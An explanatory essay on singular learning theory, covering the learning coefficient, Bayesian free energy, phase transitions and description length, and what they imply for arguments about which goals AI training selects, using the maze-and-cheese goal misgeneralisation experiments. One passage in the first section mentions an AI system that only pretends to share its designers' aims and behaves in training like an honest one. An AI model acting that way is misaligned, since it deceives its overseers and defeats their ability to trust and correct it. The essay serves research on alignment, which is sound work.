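# Singular learning theory as a measure of simplicity in arguments about what AI training selects

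## Why arguments about what AI systems learn rely on a measure of simplicity

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over roughly the past twenty years. It deals with models, such as the neural networks behind most current AI, in which different settings of the adjustable numbers can yield the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, indicates roughly how much the numbers around a given solution can vary before the predictions get worse. Some AI safety researchers treat it as a measure of how simple that solution is. They are interested in it because of arguments about which goals or concepts an AI system will acquire in training. People who make these arguments usually hold that training favours the simplest solution, by which they usually mean the one that the shortest computer program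 could express.

A neural network uses d adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. One complete setting of the weights is written w, and weight space is the set of all possible settings. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss L(w), which is the average prediction error of the network with weights w over the whole distribution of data it might receive. The full distribution isn't available, so training uses L_n(w), the same average over n training samples. Error usually means the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer, so a network that always gives the right answer a probability of one half has a loss of one bit.

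### What the training data leave open

Different settings of a network's weights can give the same low loss. Some of these settings compute the same function. As the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, one can often scale up the weights that lead into a neuron and scale down those that lead out of it without changing anything the network does. Anyone who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore this difference. The serious ambiguity is between settings that agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs.

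Some settings of a network's parameters fit the training data but do badly on new data. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a standard dataset random labels and found that ordinary networks could fit even these almost perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) discuss this result at length in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A network that flexible can presumably also fit the true labels on its training images together with random labels on other images. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on true labels, the networks did well on new images. Something besides fit to the data must therefore steer training towards some solutions over others, and this is called inductive bias.

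D'Amour and colleagues formalised the problem in 2020 as underspecification. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes an underspecified training pipeline as one that can produce many distinct predictors that perform alike in validation but differently in deployment. Networks with matching scores can also differ internally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the term Rashomon set for all the models within a small tolerance of the best loss, and cites earlier work in which the importance of particular features varied substantially across that set. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) gives the classic case of why this is a safety concern, which is a system that only pretends to share its designers' aims and so behaves in training exactly as an honest one would.

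For example, suppose a network controls a mouse in a maze and earns a reward whenever the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The maze changes from one episode to the next, but the cheese is always in the same corner. After training, the network may have learned the goal "go to the cheese" or the goal "go to the corner", and nobody could determine which from its training rewards. "Goal" here means only the target that the network's behaviour tracks when circumstances change.

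In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, later made the ambiguity precise. A maze fails to distinguish the two goals if every best policy for reaching the corner is also a best policy for reaching the cheese. They proved that if the share of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than the shortfall in reward allowed for a nearly optimal policy, then some nearly optimal policy pursues the corner wherever the cheese is. In their version of the game, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about one maze in ten distinguished the two. But the theorem,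 as they note, establishes only that the wrong goal is possible. It doesn't explain why training would select a corner-seeking policy over the many others that would earn nearly the same reward.

There are more than two candidate goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses a related network from the original experiment, trained with the cheese placed anywhere within a five-by-five block at the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese about 71 per cent of the time, and the distance to the cheese helped predict its choice. "Go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise to the corner" is therefore a plausible third goal, and anyone who compares only two goals may leave out the one that training selected.

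### The argument from simplicity

Langosco and colleagues guessed that a model may learn a stand-in goal instead of the intended one because the stand-in uses features that are simpler, or that the model's inductive bias favours for some other reason.

1. Several solutions fit the training data about equally well and behave differently elsewhere.
2. Among solutions that fit equally well, training favours those that are simpler by some measure M.
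3. Solution X is simpler by M than its rivals.
4. So training is likelier to produce X than its rivals.

Writers on AI risk have applied this pattern to much weightier goals than cheese, deceptive ones included.

Bayesian statistics makes this pattern precise. A prior φ(w) assigns probability to each region of weight space before any data arrive. It might put three times as much probability on corner-seeking weights as on cheese-seeking ones. The posterior, which is the distribution after the data arrive, is proportional to φ(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w)), with the loss in natural-logarithm units. If both kinds of weights have the same training loss, the exponential factor cancels from their ratio, so the odds are still three to one after a million mazes with the cheese in the corner. The prior therefore determines the odds between solutions that fit the data equally well, and a measure of simplicity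 is a proposal about what that prior looks like. In a network, the relevant quantity is the total prior probability of all the nearly optimal weights around a solution, and the learning coefficient describes how fast that total shrinks as the amount of data grows and the required fit becomes closer. Actual training does not compute a posterior, and how closely its results resemble draws from one is an open question.

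The claim that training favours simple solutions has content only if someone chooses the measure of simplicity without first looking at what training produced. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so one can always say after the fact that it has a bias towards some sort of simplicity.

M must also stay the same throughout the argument. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that, for linear regression with at least as many features as data points, the standard training method provably ends at the perfectly fitting solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. It would be a mistake to take this as evidence that training favours simplicity and then rank candidate goals by how short they sound in English, because that switches the measure from small weights to short descriptions. Connecting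 small weights to short programs requires a separate argument. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attempts to provide one.

The prediction that the mouse will go to the corner requires training to have a bias, but the bias doesn't have to be a good one. The prediction can therefore hold even if Sterkenburg and colleagues are right in their common objection that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with success on new data, and that people have used the word "simplicity" as a substitute for one.

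### The candidates for M

Statisticians have long counted parameters when comparing models of different sizes. The Bayesian information criterion scores a model by its total loss on n samples plus a penalty of (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters, and prefers the model with the lowest score. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the penalty from the posterior. With a lot of data, the posterior concentrates on weights close to the best fit. The range of these weights is about 1/√n wide in each of the d directions, so their volume shrinks like n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. With ten parameters and a thousand samples, the penalty is about 35.

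Counting parameters doesn't help with the mouse, because the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker are two settings of the same network. They have the same d (3.5 million in the network that Mini and colleagues studied), so the penalties cancel. Parameter count can also mislead about what a family of functions can do. The sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues recall that the family has infinite capacity, meaning that for any number of suitably placed points and any pattern of labels on them, some α reproduces the pattern.

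Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model, or a model plus the data, in an agreed code. In the two-part code that *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) sets out, the sender first transmits the model's parameters and then the labels, which take fewer bits the better the model predicts them. To send the results of a thousand tosses of a bent coin, the sender would use about five bits to state the coin's bias to a sensible precision and the rest to encode the tosses. Five bits is half of log₂ 1000, which fits a general rule. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (2015) shows that stating k parameters to a precision of about 1/√n adds (k/2) log n to the code length, so this code and the Bayesian information criterion agree. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the same leading term,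 but only under regularity conditions, and neural networks violate the usual ones. For a neural network, the sender has to choose how finely to round each weight, and this choice affects the trade-off between model and data.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict which features a network will learn. The networks in the study had to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They could use the digit's colour, which was easy but unreliable, its shape, which was dependable, or a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which was highly informative but took many bits to memorise. The paper scores each model by adding its description length to n times the extra bits per label needed because its predictions are imperfect, where n is the number of training examples. As n grew, the networks shifted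 from one feature to another as these totals predicted, adopting features with longer descriptions once they saved more bits on the labels than they added to the description.

The same calculation works for the mouse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "corner" takes 100 bits to state and "cheese" takes 160. If the cheese is always in the corner, the extra 60 bits save nothing, however many mazes the network sees. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a hundred, and a corner-seeker wastes three bits on each of those, the longer description makes up for its extra length after 2,000 mazes. By this calculation, any share of such mazes above zero is eventually enough, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about a tenth. Their result doesn't refute the calculation, because their training runs were finite, but their experiment also didn't show that description length decided the outcome.

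The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) replaces the agreed code with arbitrary programs. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a chosen universal machine, which is a computer that can simulate any other. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. No algorithm can compute K in every case.

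Solomonoff induction bases its prior on program length. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines the prior probability of a string as the chance that a universal machine prints something starting with that string when coin flips determine its program. Each program that produces such output contributes 2^(−ℓ) to this probability, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable a priori.

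A speed prior penalizes running time as well as length. In the variant that Filan and colleagues propose, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time reduces the contribution as much as adding one bit of length. In Schmidhuber's original speed prior of 2002, the contribution is 2^(−2ℓ)/t up to a constant factor, so each bit of length counts twice as much.

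### Where the measures disagree

Suppose two programs steer the mouse equally well through every training maze. Program A is 100 bits long and finds a route by trying possibilities, which takes 2^50 steps. Program B is 130 bits long and follows ready-made rules, which takes 2^10 steps. Each program's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of its contribution to the prior.

| Prior | Cost in bits | Program A | Program B | Likelier program |
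|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | ℓ | 100 | 130 | A |
| Speed prior, 2016 variant | ℓ + log₂ t | 150 | 140 | B |
| Speed prior, 2002 original | 2ℓ + log₂ t | 250 | 270 | A |

The Solomonoff prior makes A about a billion times likelier than B, while the 2016 speed prior makes B about a thousand times likelier than A. Even the two speed priors differ on which is likelier. So someone who knew that training favours "simple" programs still wouldn't know whether to expect A or B.

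Even if simplicity is measured by program length, that length depends on the machine that runs the program. Any two universal machines agree on K up to a constant, since each can imitate the other with a translation program of fixed size. But Sterkenburg warns that for a single object, the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on which two machines one picks. "Go to the corner" sounds shorter than "go to the cheese", because the corner is a fixed pair of coordinates and the cheese has to be found. If the machine has a built-in instruction for locating yellow objects, "go to the cheese" may be shorter. The networks in the maze experiments are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, which is somewhat like having such an instruction. It is therefore hard to guess from the English sentences how the two goals compare inside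 such a network.

The learning coefficient is another candidate for M, and its appeal is that it comes from the statistics of networks rather than from a theory of programs. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that in a simplified cheese game, corner-seeking policies appeared earlier in training than cheese-seeking ones and had lower estimated coefficients. The coefficient here matches the everyday judgement that the corner is the simpler goal, but a case where two measures agree cannot show which of them training follows. To decide whether the learning coefficient should replace program length in arguments about learned goals, researchers need to know for which goals the two make different predictions, and which experiments on those goals could distinguish between them.

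## The learning coefficient and the Bayesian free energy

The learning coefficient describes how much of the weight space around a solution has nearly the same loss. Let w* be a solution whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby weights, and let ε be a small tolerance. V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights w whose excess loss, ΔL(w) = L(w) − L(w*), is at most ε. This volume is d-dimensional for a network with d weights, so it is a length when d = 1 and an area when d = 2.

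V(ε) is not a usable measure of simplicity by itself, because its value depends on the tolerance and there is no natural tolerance to choose. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, get round this by looking at how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. For small ε the volume follows the law

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, which lies between 1 and d, and c is a positive constant. If V(ε) covers only a neighbourhood of w*, then λ is the local learning coefficient of w*. If it covers the whole of weight space and w* is a best solution overall, λ is the global one.

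When m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, which leaves half of it if λ = 1 and less than a thousandth if λ = 10. A multiplicity above 1 slows the shrinkage slightly, but λ matters much more because a logarithm changes so slowly. In this theory, a solution with a lower λ is simpler because it keeps a larger share of its surrounding volume as the tolerance shrinks.

### Four examples

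Let every weight lie between −1 and 1.

If the excess loss is w1² + w2², the weights within the tolerance form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

If the excess loss is w1² and the second weight has no effect, the excess loss is at most ε when w1 is within √ε of zero, and w2 can take any value in its range. These weights form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.

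If the excess loss is w1²w2², it is at most ε when the product of the two weights, ignoring signs, is at most s = √ε. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every value of w2 qualifies when w1 is below s, which gives an area of s. When w1 is above s, w2 can only go up to s/w1, and adding up these lengths gives an area of s·log(1/s). The four quarters have a total area of 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). For small ε the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

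If there is a single weight w and the excess loss is w⁴, the excess loss is below ε when w is within ε^(1/4) of zero. This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| Excess loss | λ | m | Share of all weights within ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share within ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| w1², w2 free | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |

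Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, as in the disc example, meaning that only one setting of the weights is best and the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. The weights within the tolerance then form an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Each weight in a regular model therefore contributes 1/2 to λ. A free weight, like w2 in the strip, contributes 0. If the loss rises more slowly than the square of a weight, that weight contributes an amount between 0 and 1/2, such as 1/4 for a fourth power or 1/6 for a sixth.

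Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives two rules for combining such pieces. If the excess loss is a sum of functions of separate weights, their coefficients add. If it is a product of functions of separate weights, the smallest coefficient applies. The product rule explains why w1²w2² has the coefficient 1/2. It also shows that counting the directions in which the loss curves is not enough to find λ. Where both weights are zero, w1²w2² has no curvature in any direction, so the count would be zero.

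For functions that don't separate so neatly, mathematicians change coordinates until the excess loss becomes a product of even powers, u1^(2k1) · … · ud^(2kd), times a factor that is never zero. Hironaka proved in 1964 that this is always possible for analytic functions, meaning those that equal a power series around every point, though it may take several overlapping sets of coordinates. The change of coordinates also distorts volumes, by a factor that behaves like |u1|^h1 · … · |ud|^hd. Coordinate j then has the exponent (hj + 1)/(2kj), and λ is the smallest of these exponents across all the sets. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in any one set with this smallest exponent. Since the k's and h's are whole numbers, λ is always a rational number. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold.

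Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calculates λ for a small neural network with three weights whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. That calculation uses four sets of coordinates, but the two rules give a shortcut. Replacing c with c′ = ab + c turns the excess loss into c′² + a²b⁴. This substitution preserves volume, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) recalls that smooth analytic changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. The first term contributes 1/2. In the second, a alone would give 1/2 and b alone 1/4, so the product rule gives 1/4. The total is 3/4, which agrees with Watanabe's result and is half the value of 3/2 for a regular model with three weights.

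This network fits the data exactly whenever c is zero and either a or b is also zero. All these weights give the same predictions, but they don't all have the same local learning coefficient, because it depends on the point in weight space and not just on the function computed there. Where a is zero and b is not, the excess loss behaves like c′² + a², so λ = 1. Where b is zero and a is not, it behaves like c′² + b⁴, so λ = 3/4.

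### From volume to free energy

The volume law matters for Bayesian learning because the posterior probability of a region depends on how many of its weights fit the data well. The total unnormalised posterior weight is

Z_n = ∫ φ(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w)) dw,

where φ is the prior and L_n the training loss. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, so a low free energy means a large total. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits this quantity exactly into two parts. One is the total training loss, averaged over the posterior. The other is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is large when the data leave only a small part of the prior's range plausible. A low free energy requires a good fit that doesn't depend on very precise weights.

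For large n, the formula that Watanabe proved is

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

It follows from the volume law in three steps. The first is to factor the loss of the best solution out of the integral. This leaves e^(−n·L_n(w*)) multiplied by the integral of φ(w)·e^(−n·ΔL(w)), if we ignore for now the difference between the excess loss on the sample and on the full distribution.

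Second, group the weights by their excess loss t. By the volume law, the prior probability at excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1)·(log 1/t)^(m−1). Measuring volume with the prior changes only the constant c, as long as the prior is smooth and positive near the solution. The integral over d weights is now an integral over the single number t, with each level multiplied by e^(−nt).

Third, substituting s = nt brings out a factor of n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and the rest approaches a constant, which is c·Γ(λ+1) when m = 1. (The gamma function Γ(λ+1) equals λ factorial when λ is a whole number.) Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives the formula. Roughly speaking, the factor e^(−nt) makes weights with excess loss much above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral is about as large as V(1/n), which is about n^(−λ).

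For example, when ΔL = w² and n = 10,000, the rough estimate V(1/n) is 0.02, which is close to the integral of e^(−n·w²), 0.0177.

The first step ignored sampling noise. At excess loss t, the total excess loss over n samples is about nt, and random variation changes it by an amount of order √(nt). For the weights that matter, nt stays moderate as n grows, so the noise does too. The noise therefore affects only the bounded term and doesn't change λ log n.

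That argument works only if the noise is small wherever the excess loss is small, which the theorem assumes. For each sample, the log ratio is the logarithm of the probability that the best weights give it divided by the probability that w gives it. The average of the log ratio over the data distribution is the excess loss, and the average of its square must be at most a fixed multiple of the excess loss. The theorem also assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, the weights lie in a bounded region, the log ratio is an analytic function of the weights, and all the best weights give the same predictions. The noise condition holds if the data are realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces their distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how reasonable the noise condition is for networks trained on real data.

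The prior also has to be positive at the solution. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often choose to avoid building in an opinion, is zero at the degenerate points that lower λ. Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 with that prior. A Bayesian preference for degenerate solutions therefore depends on a prior that doesn't exclude them. An ordinary bell-shaped prior on each weight meets this condition.

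In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion. That criterion gives the corner-seeking mouse and the cheese-seeking mouse the same penalty, but the penalties can differ when λ replaces d/2.

### Comparing two solutions

To compare solutions, restrict the integral to a region around each one. Lau and colleagues show that the same formula then holds for each region with its own local coefficient, provided that no equally good solution in the region is more degenerate than the one at its centre. The posterior odds between two regions are e raised to the difference of their free energies. If the best losses are equal, the loss terms cancel, and if both multiplicities are 1, the odds of region 1 against region 2 are

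a constant × n^(λ2−λ1).

Each doubling of the data multiplies the odds in favour of the region with the lower coefficient by 2 to the power of the difference between the two coefficients. *Patterning* (2026) calls this effect "internal model selection", since a single network's posterior concentrates on the simplest of several equally good solutions.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) contains an example small enough to check by hand. Its excess loss behaves like q²[(c−a)² + (q−c)²], where q and c are the weights and a is a nonzero constant. The loss is minimal on the line q = 0 and at the isolated point q = c = a. Near the line, the second factor is roughly constant, so the nearly optimal weights form a strip and λ = 1/2. Near the point, the first factor is roughly constant, so they form a disc and λ = 1. The odds in favour of the line therefore grow like √n. The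 prior changes these odds only by a constant factor, but a large factor can take a lot of data to overcome. If the prior favours the point by a thousand to one, the odds become even after about a million samples. If the learning coefficients differed by 50 instead of 1/2, multiplying the amount of data by 1.15 would change the odds by a factor of a thousand.

In the earlier example, no amount of data changed the three-to-one prior odds because all the weights in both groups had exactly the same training loss. Neither group's volume shrinks, so both coefficients are zero. In a network with analytic loss, by contrast, a region around a solution normally also contains weights that are slightly worse than the best. More data make these weights steadily less probable, and they make up a larger share of the region with the higher coefficient.

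The formula concerns prediction error, but the mouse learns from rewards. Elliott and colleagues prove a corresponding formula for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. Regret is the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best possible. If the cheese is always in the corner, the best corner-seeking and cheese-seeking weights both have zero regret, and as samples increase, the posterior odds in favour of whichever has the lower coefficient grow without limit. They point out that with few samples, the constant terms can still determine which the posterior favours.

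The odds between two solutions can also change with n even when the solutions behave identically. In the three-weight network, for example, the odds of the exact fits with b = 0 over those with a = 0 grow in proportion to n^(1/4). *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) finds the same possibility for Turing machines, the standard idealised computers, by embedding their codes in a continuous space of noisy codes. Two algorithms that produce the same outputs can have different geometry around them, so a Bayesian posterior can favour one over the other. An argument about which goal a network learns may therefore have to specify how the network computes its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

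### When the simpler solution fits slightly worse

Solutions rarely have exactly equal losses. Suppose that solution A has λ = 50 and solution B has λ = 100, and that A's loss is higher by 0.001. Leaving out the lower-order terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is

50 log n − 0.001 n.

| Samples n | Log odds for A | Region with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 344 | A |
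| 50,000 | 491 | A |
| 500,000 | 156 | A |
| 660,000 | 10 | A |
| 680,000 | −9 | B |
| 1,000,000 | −309 | B |

The two regions are equally probable when n/log n = 50,000, at about 670,000 samples. Nearly all the posterior probability is on A before that point and on B after it. If A's disadvantage were 0.0005 instead, the switch would happen at about 1.4 million samples, and with no disadvantage it would never happen.

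The posterior shifts abruptly from A to B. At 660,000 samples the odds are about 22,000 to one for A. With three per cent more data, at 680,000 samples, they are about 5,000 to one for B. The two solutions may lie far apart in weight space. In a regular model, by contrast, the posterior settles around one best point and narrows as the data accumulate.

This is why researchers speak of a Bayesian phase transition. In physics, a substance at a fixed pressure takes the form with the lowest free energy. As ice is heated, the free energies of ice and water change gradually, and at the melting point water's becomes the lower of the two. Here the number of samples corresponds to temperature. Watanabe shows that the free energy of the whole network is, to leading order, the smallest of the free energies of its regions, so the posterior jumps to a different region whenever that region's free energy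 becomes the smallest. In the example, λ rises from 50 to 100 at the transition and the loss falls by 0.001.

The figure of 670,000 is only a first approximation, because the constants left out of the calculation can be large. Suppose V(ε) is exactly ε^λ for both solutions. The gamma functions from the derivation then add log 50! to A's side and log 100! to B's. The second is larger by 215, which moves the transition to about 434,000 samples. The leading terms still give the right order of events, but predicting when a particular network will switch also requires the constants. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic for a related reason, and develops a framework for finite samples.

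Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this calculation to AI alignment. In their example, A is a simple solution that departs from what the designers intended, and B is a complicated one that matches it. Even if B fits the training data best, the posterior favours A as long as n/log n is below the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. So designers who specify their intentions perfectly could still get a simplified version of them unless they supply enough data.

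However, the calculation assumes that the intended solution has the higher coefficient. The formula gives no reason to expect this, and if the intended solution had the lower coefficient, the same effect would favour it. The argument is also about the posterior, not ordinary training.

### Generalisation error

The same coefficient determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. Such a learner averages the predictions of all the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Its generalisation error G_n is the divergence between the true distribution and this averaged prediction. If the data are realizable, the expected error is

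E[G_n] = λ/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

This follows from the free energy. Z_n is the probability that the learner would have assigned in advance to the whole sequence of n samples, so F_n is its total prediction loss over the sequence. The increase from F_n to F_(n+1) is the loss on the next sample. Part of that loss comes from randomness in the data that no model could predict. The rest is on average λ log(n+1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. With 100,000 samples, a regular model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500 and an expected error of 0.005, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has an expected error of 0.0005.

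If the data are not realizable but the other assumptions hold, the error also includes the amount by which the best weights fall short of the true distribution. Measured from B's best loss, the expected error is 0.001 + 50/n for a learner confined to the region around A and 100/n for one confined to the region around B. These are equal at 50,000 samples. With more data than that, B predicts better, but the posterior gives A more probability until about 670,000 samples. At 200,000 samples, A's error is two and a half times B's, while the odds in favour of A are still e^410 to one.

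The delay occurs because the free energy adds up the errors on all the samples so far. By the time B starts to predict better, its total is already higher than A's by 491, and it makes up less than 0.001 of this with each further sample. Watanabe states the general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error.

If the solutions fit equally well, the conflict disappears. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the posterior then concentrates on the solutions with the smallest λ, which also have the lowest generalisation error, λ/n. But λ/n is the error on new samples from the training distribution. For the mouse, those samples are more mazes with the cheese in the corner, so a low λ is no evidence that the mouse would find cheese placed anywhere else.

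## The learning coefficient and description length

The penalty λ log n in the free energy can also be expressed in bits. Any assignment of probabilities to possible data gives a code in which data of probability p take −log₂ p bits. A Bayesian learner assigns probability Z_n to the whole sample before seeing it, so F_n divided by log 2 is the length in bits of the message that conveys the sample to someone with the same learner. *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) equates free energy with this message length for models in which many weight settings give the same distribution. But the message averages over all the weights and doesn't specify which solution the learner reached. Arguments about learned goals concern particular solutions, so the relevant quantity is the number of bits needed to specify one.

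### The classical price of a model

A two-part code describes a model and then the data. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that only the second part has an obvious code. The same model can have a short description in one code and a long one in another, so choosing a code for the first part requires some further principle. The classical choice is to list the weights to a sensible number of digits.

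Suppose the sender rounds each of d weights to a grid with spacing δ. The code for the rounded weights has length d log(1/δ), up to a constant. Near a quadratic minimum, rounding adds roughly cδ² to the loss for each weight, where c depends on the curvature, so rounding all d weights lengthens the code for n samples by about cdnδ². The total length is smallest when δ = 1/√(2cn). At that spacing, the code for the weights has length (d/2) log n plus a constant, and rounding adds d/2 to the length of the data's code, regardless of n.

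*The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* credits the result to Rissanen and explains that further digits would be finer than the standard error of the estimate. With a million samples, each weight takes about ten bits.

This calculation uses ten bits for every weight. In the strip example, the second weight has no effect, so a sender who states it to ten bits wastes all of them. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, trace the problem to the classical assumption that the model is regular, which does not hold for neural networks.

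The tutorial also cites work by Foster and Stine showing that the classical formula is generally valid only when there are far fewer parameters than data points.

### Shorter codewords for larger volumes

Urdshals and colleagues prove that singular models have a two-part code with a lower price. They measure a code by its redundancy R_n, the length of the message minus the length that a sender who knew the true distribution would need for the data alone. If the data are realizable, their code achieves

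R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded,

where λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the true distribution in that model. The same code achieves this for every distribution that the model can express. In a regular model this is the classical price.

To build the code, the sender and receiver, who both have the network's architecture, agree on a tolerance ε. They draw up a finite list of distributions such that everything the network can express lies within a divergence of ε from something on the list. Each listed distribution then gets a codeword of length

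log (volume of weight space / volume of the weights that give predictions within ε of it).

A distribution that occupies a quarter of weight space has a two-bit codeword, and one that occupies a thousandth has a codeword of about ten bits. The sender finds the distribution that best fits the sample, replaces it with the nearest one on the list, and sends that one's codeword followed by the encoded data. By the volume law, the codeword's length is λ log(1/ε) − (m−1) log log(1/ε) plus a constant. Setting ε proportional to 1/n gives the theorem.

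However, the volume law describes the region around the true distribution, while the codeword depends on the region around a listed distribution that changes with the sample. Urdshals and colleagues handle this difference by assuming that every outcome has at least a fixed positive probability. Under this assumption, when two distributions are close, the region around either one fits inside the region around the other if the tolerance grows by a fixed factor. Increasing the tolerance this way multiplies the volume by at most a constant, so it adds at most a constant to the codeword's length.

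The four small examples from the previous section show the resulting prices.

| Excess loss | λ | Codeword at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Codeword at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 13.6 bits | 26.9 bits |
| w1², w2 free | 1/2 | 6.6 bits | 13.3 bits |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 4.2 bits | 9.9 bits |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |

Making the tolerance ten thousand times stricter adds 13.3λ bits, except in the third row, where the multiplicity of 2 makes the increase nearly a bit smaller.

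The tolerance ε has to shrink like 1/n because the two parts of the message trade off against each other. Suppose, for simplicity, that λ = 50, there are a million samples, the share of weight space within the tolerance is exactly ε^λ, and rounding adds ε to the loss on each sample.

| Tolerance ε | Bits for the model | Extra bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1,993.2 | 0.0 | 1,993.2 |
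| 1/n | 996.6 | 1.4 | 998.0 |
| 50/n | 714.4 | 72.1 | 786.5 |
| 1/√n | 498.3 | 1,442.7 | 1,941.0 |

A grid much finer than 1/n doubles the description length of the model and saves almost nothing on the data, since the best-fitting distribution already differs from the truth by about 1/n. A much coarser grid saves a logarithmic amount on the model but adds far more to the data. In this idealised case the total, λ log(1/ε) + nε, is smallest at ε = λ/n, which is still a constant divided by n, so the leading term of the theorem is the same. But the 211-bit difference between the second and third rows is a large part of the total, and it falls in the bounded term, which the theorem doesn't specify.

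The code favours large volumes only because Urdshals and colleagues designed it to. The sender and receiver could instead have agreed on a one-bit name for the true distribution, and the redundancy for that distribution would then have been one bit. The theorem doesn't claim that the code is the shortest for any particular distribution. The code's merit is that its codeword lengths come from the network rather than from anyone's opinion about what is simple.

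The tutorial describes a more neutral design, which for large samples amounts to giving all distinguishable distributions codewords of equal length. Urdshals and colleagues reject that neutrality so that a hypothesis gets a short codeword if it takes up a lot of the architecture's weight space.

The theorem also assumes that the samples are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each stretch of text that fills the model's context window as one sample. They acknowledge that the framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or from reinforcement learning, which is how the mouse learned.

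### From code length to bits per weight

Engineers compress networks by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument connecting this practice to the local learning coefficient.

Rounding to a grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^d. If the cell that contains the solution lies entirely within the region where the excess loss is at most ε, rounding can't raise the loss by more than ε. A cell that fits inside the region can't have a larger volume than the region, so they use the condition h^d ≤ V(ε) as a substitute for the requirement that it fit. Ignoring constants and the multiplicity, V(ε) is ε^λ, which gives h = ε^(λ/d) for the coarsest grid allowed. The number of grid intervals per weight is proportional to 1/h, so each weight needs about

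(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

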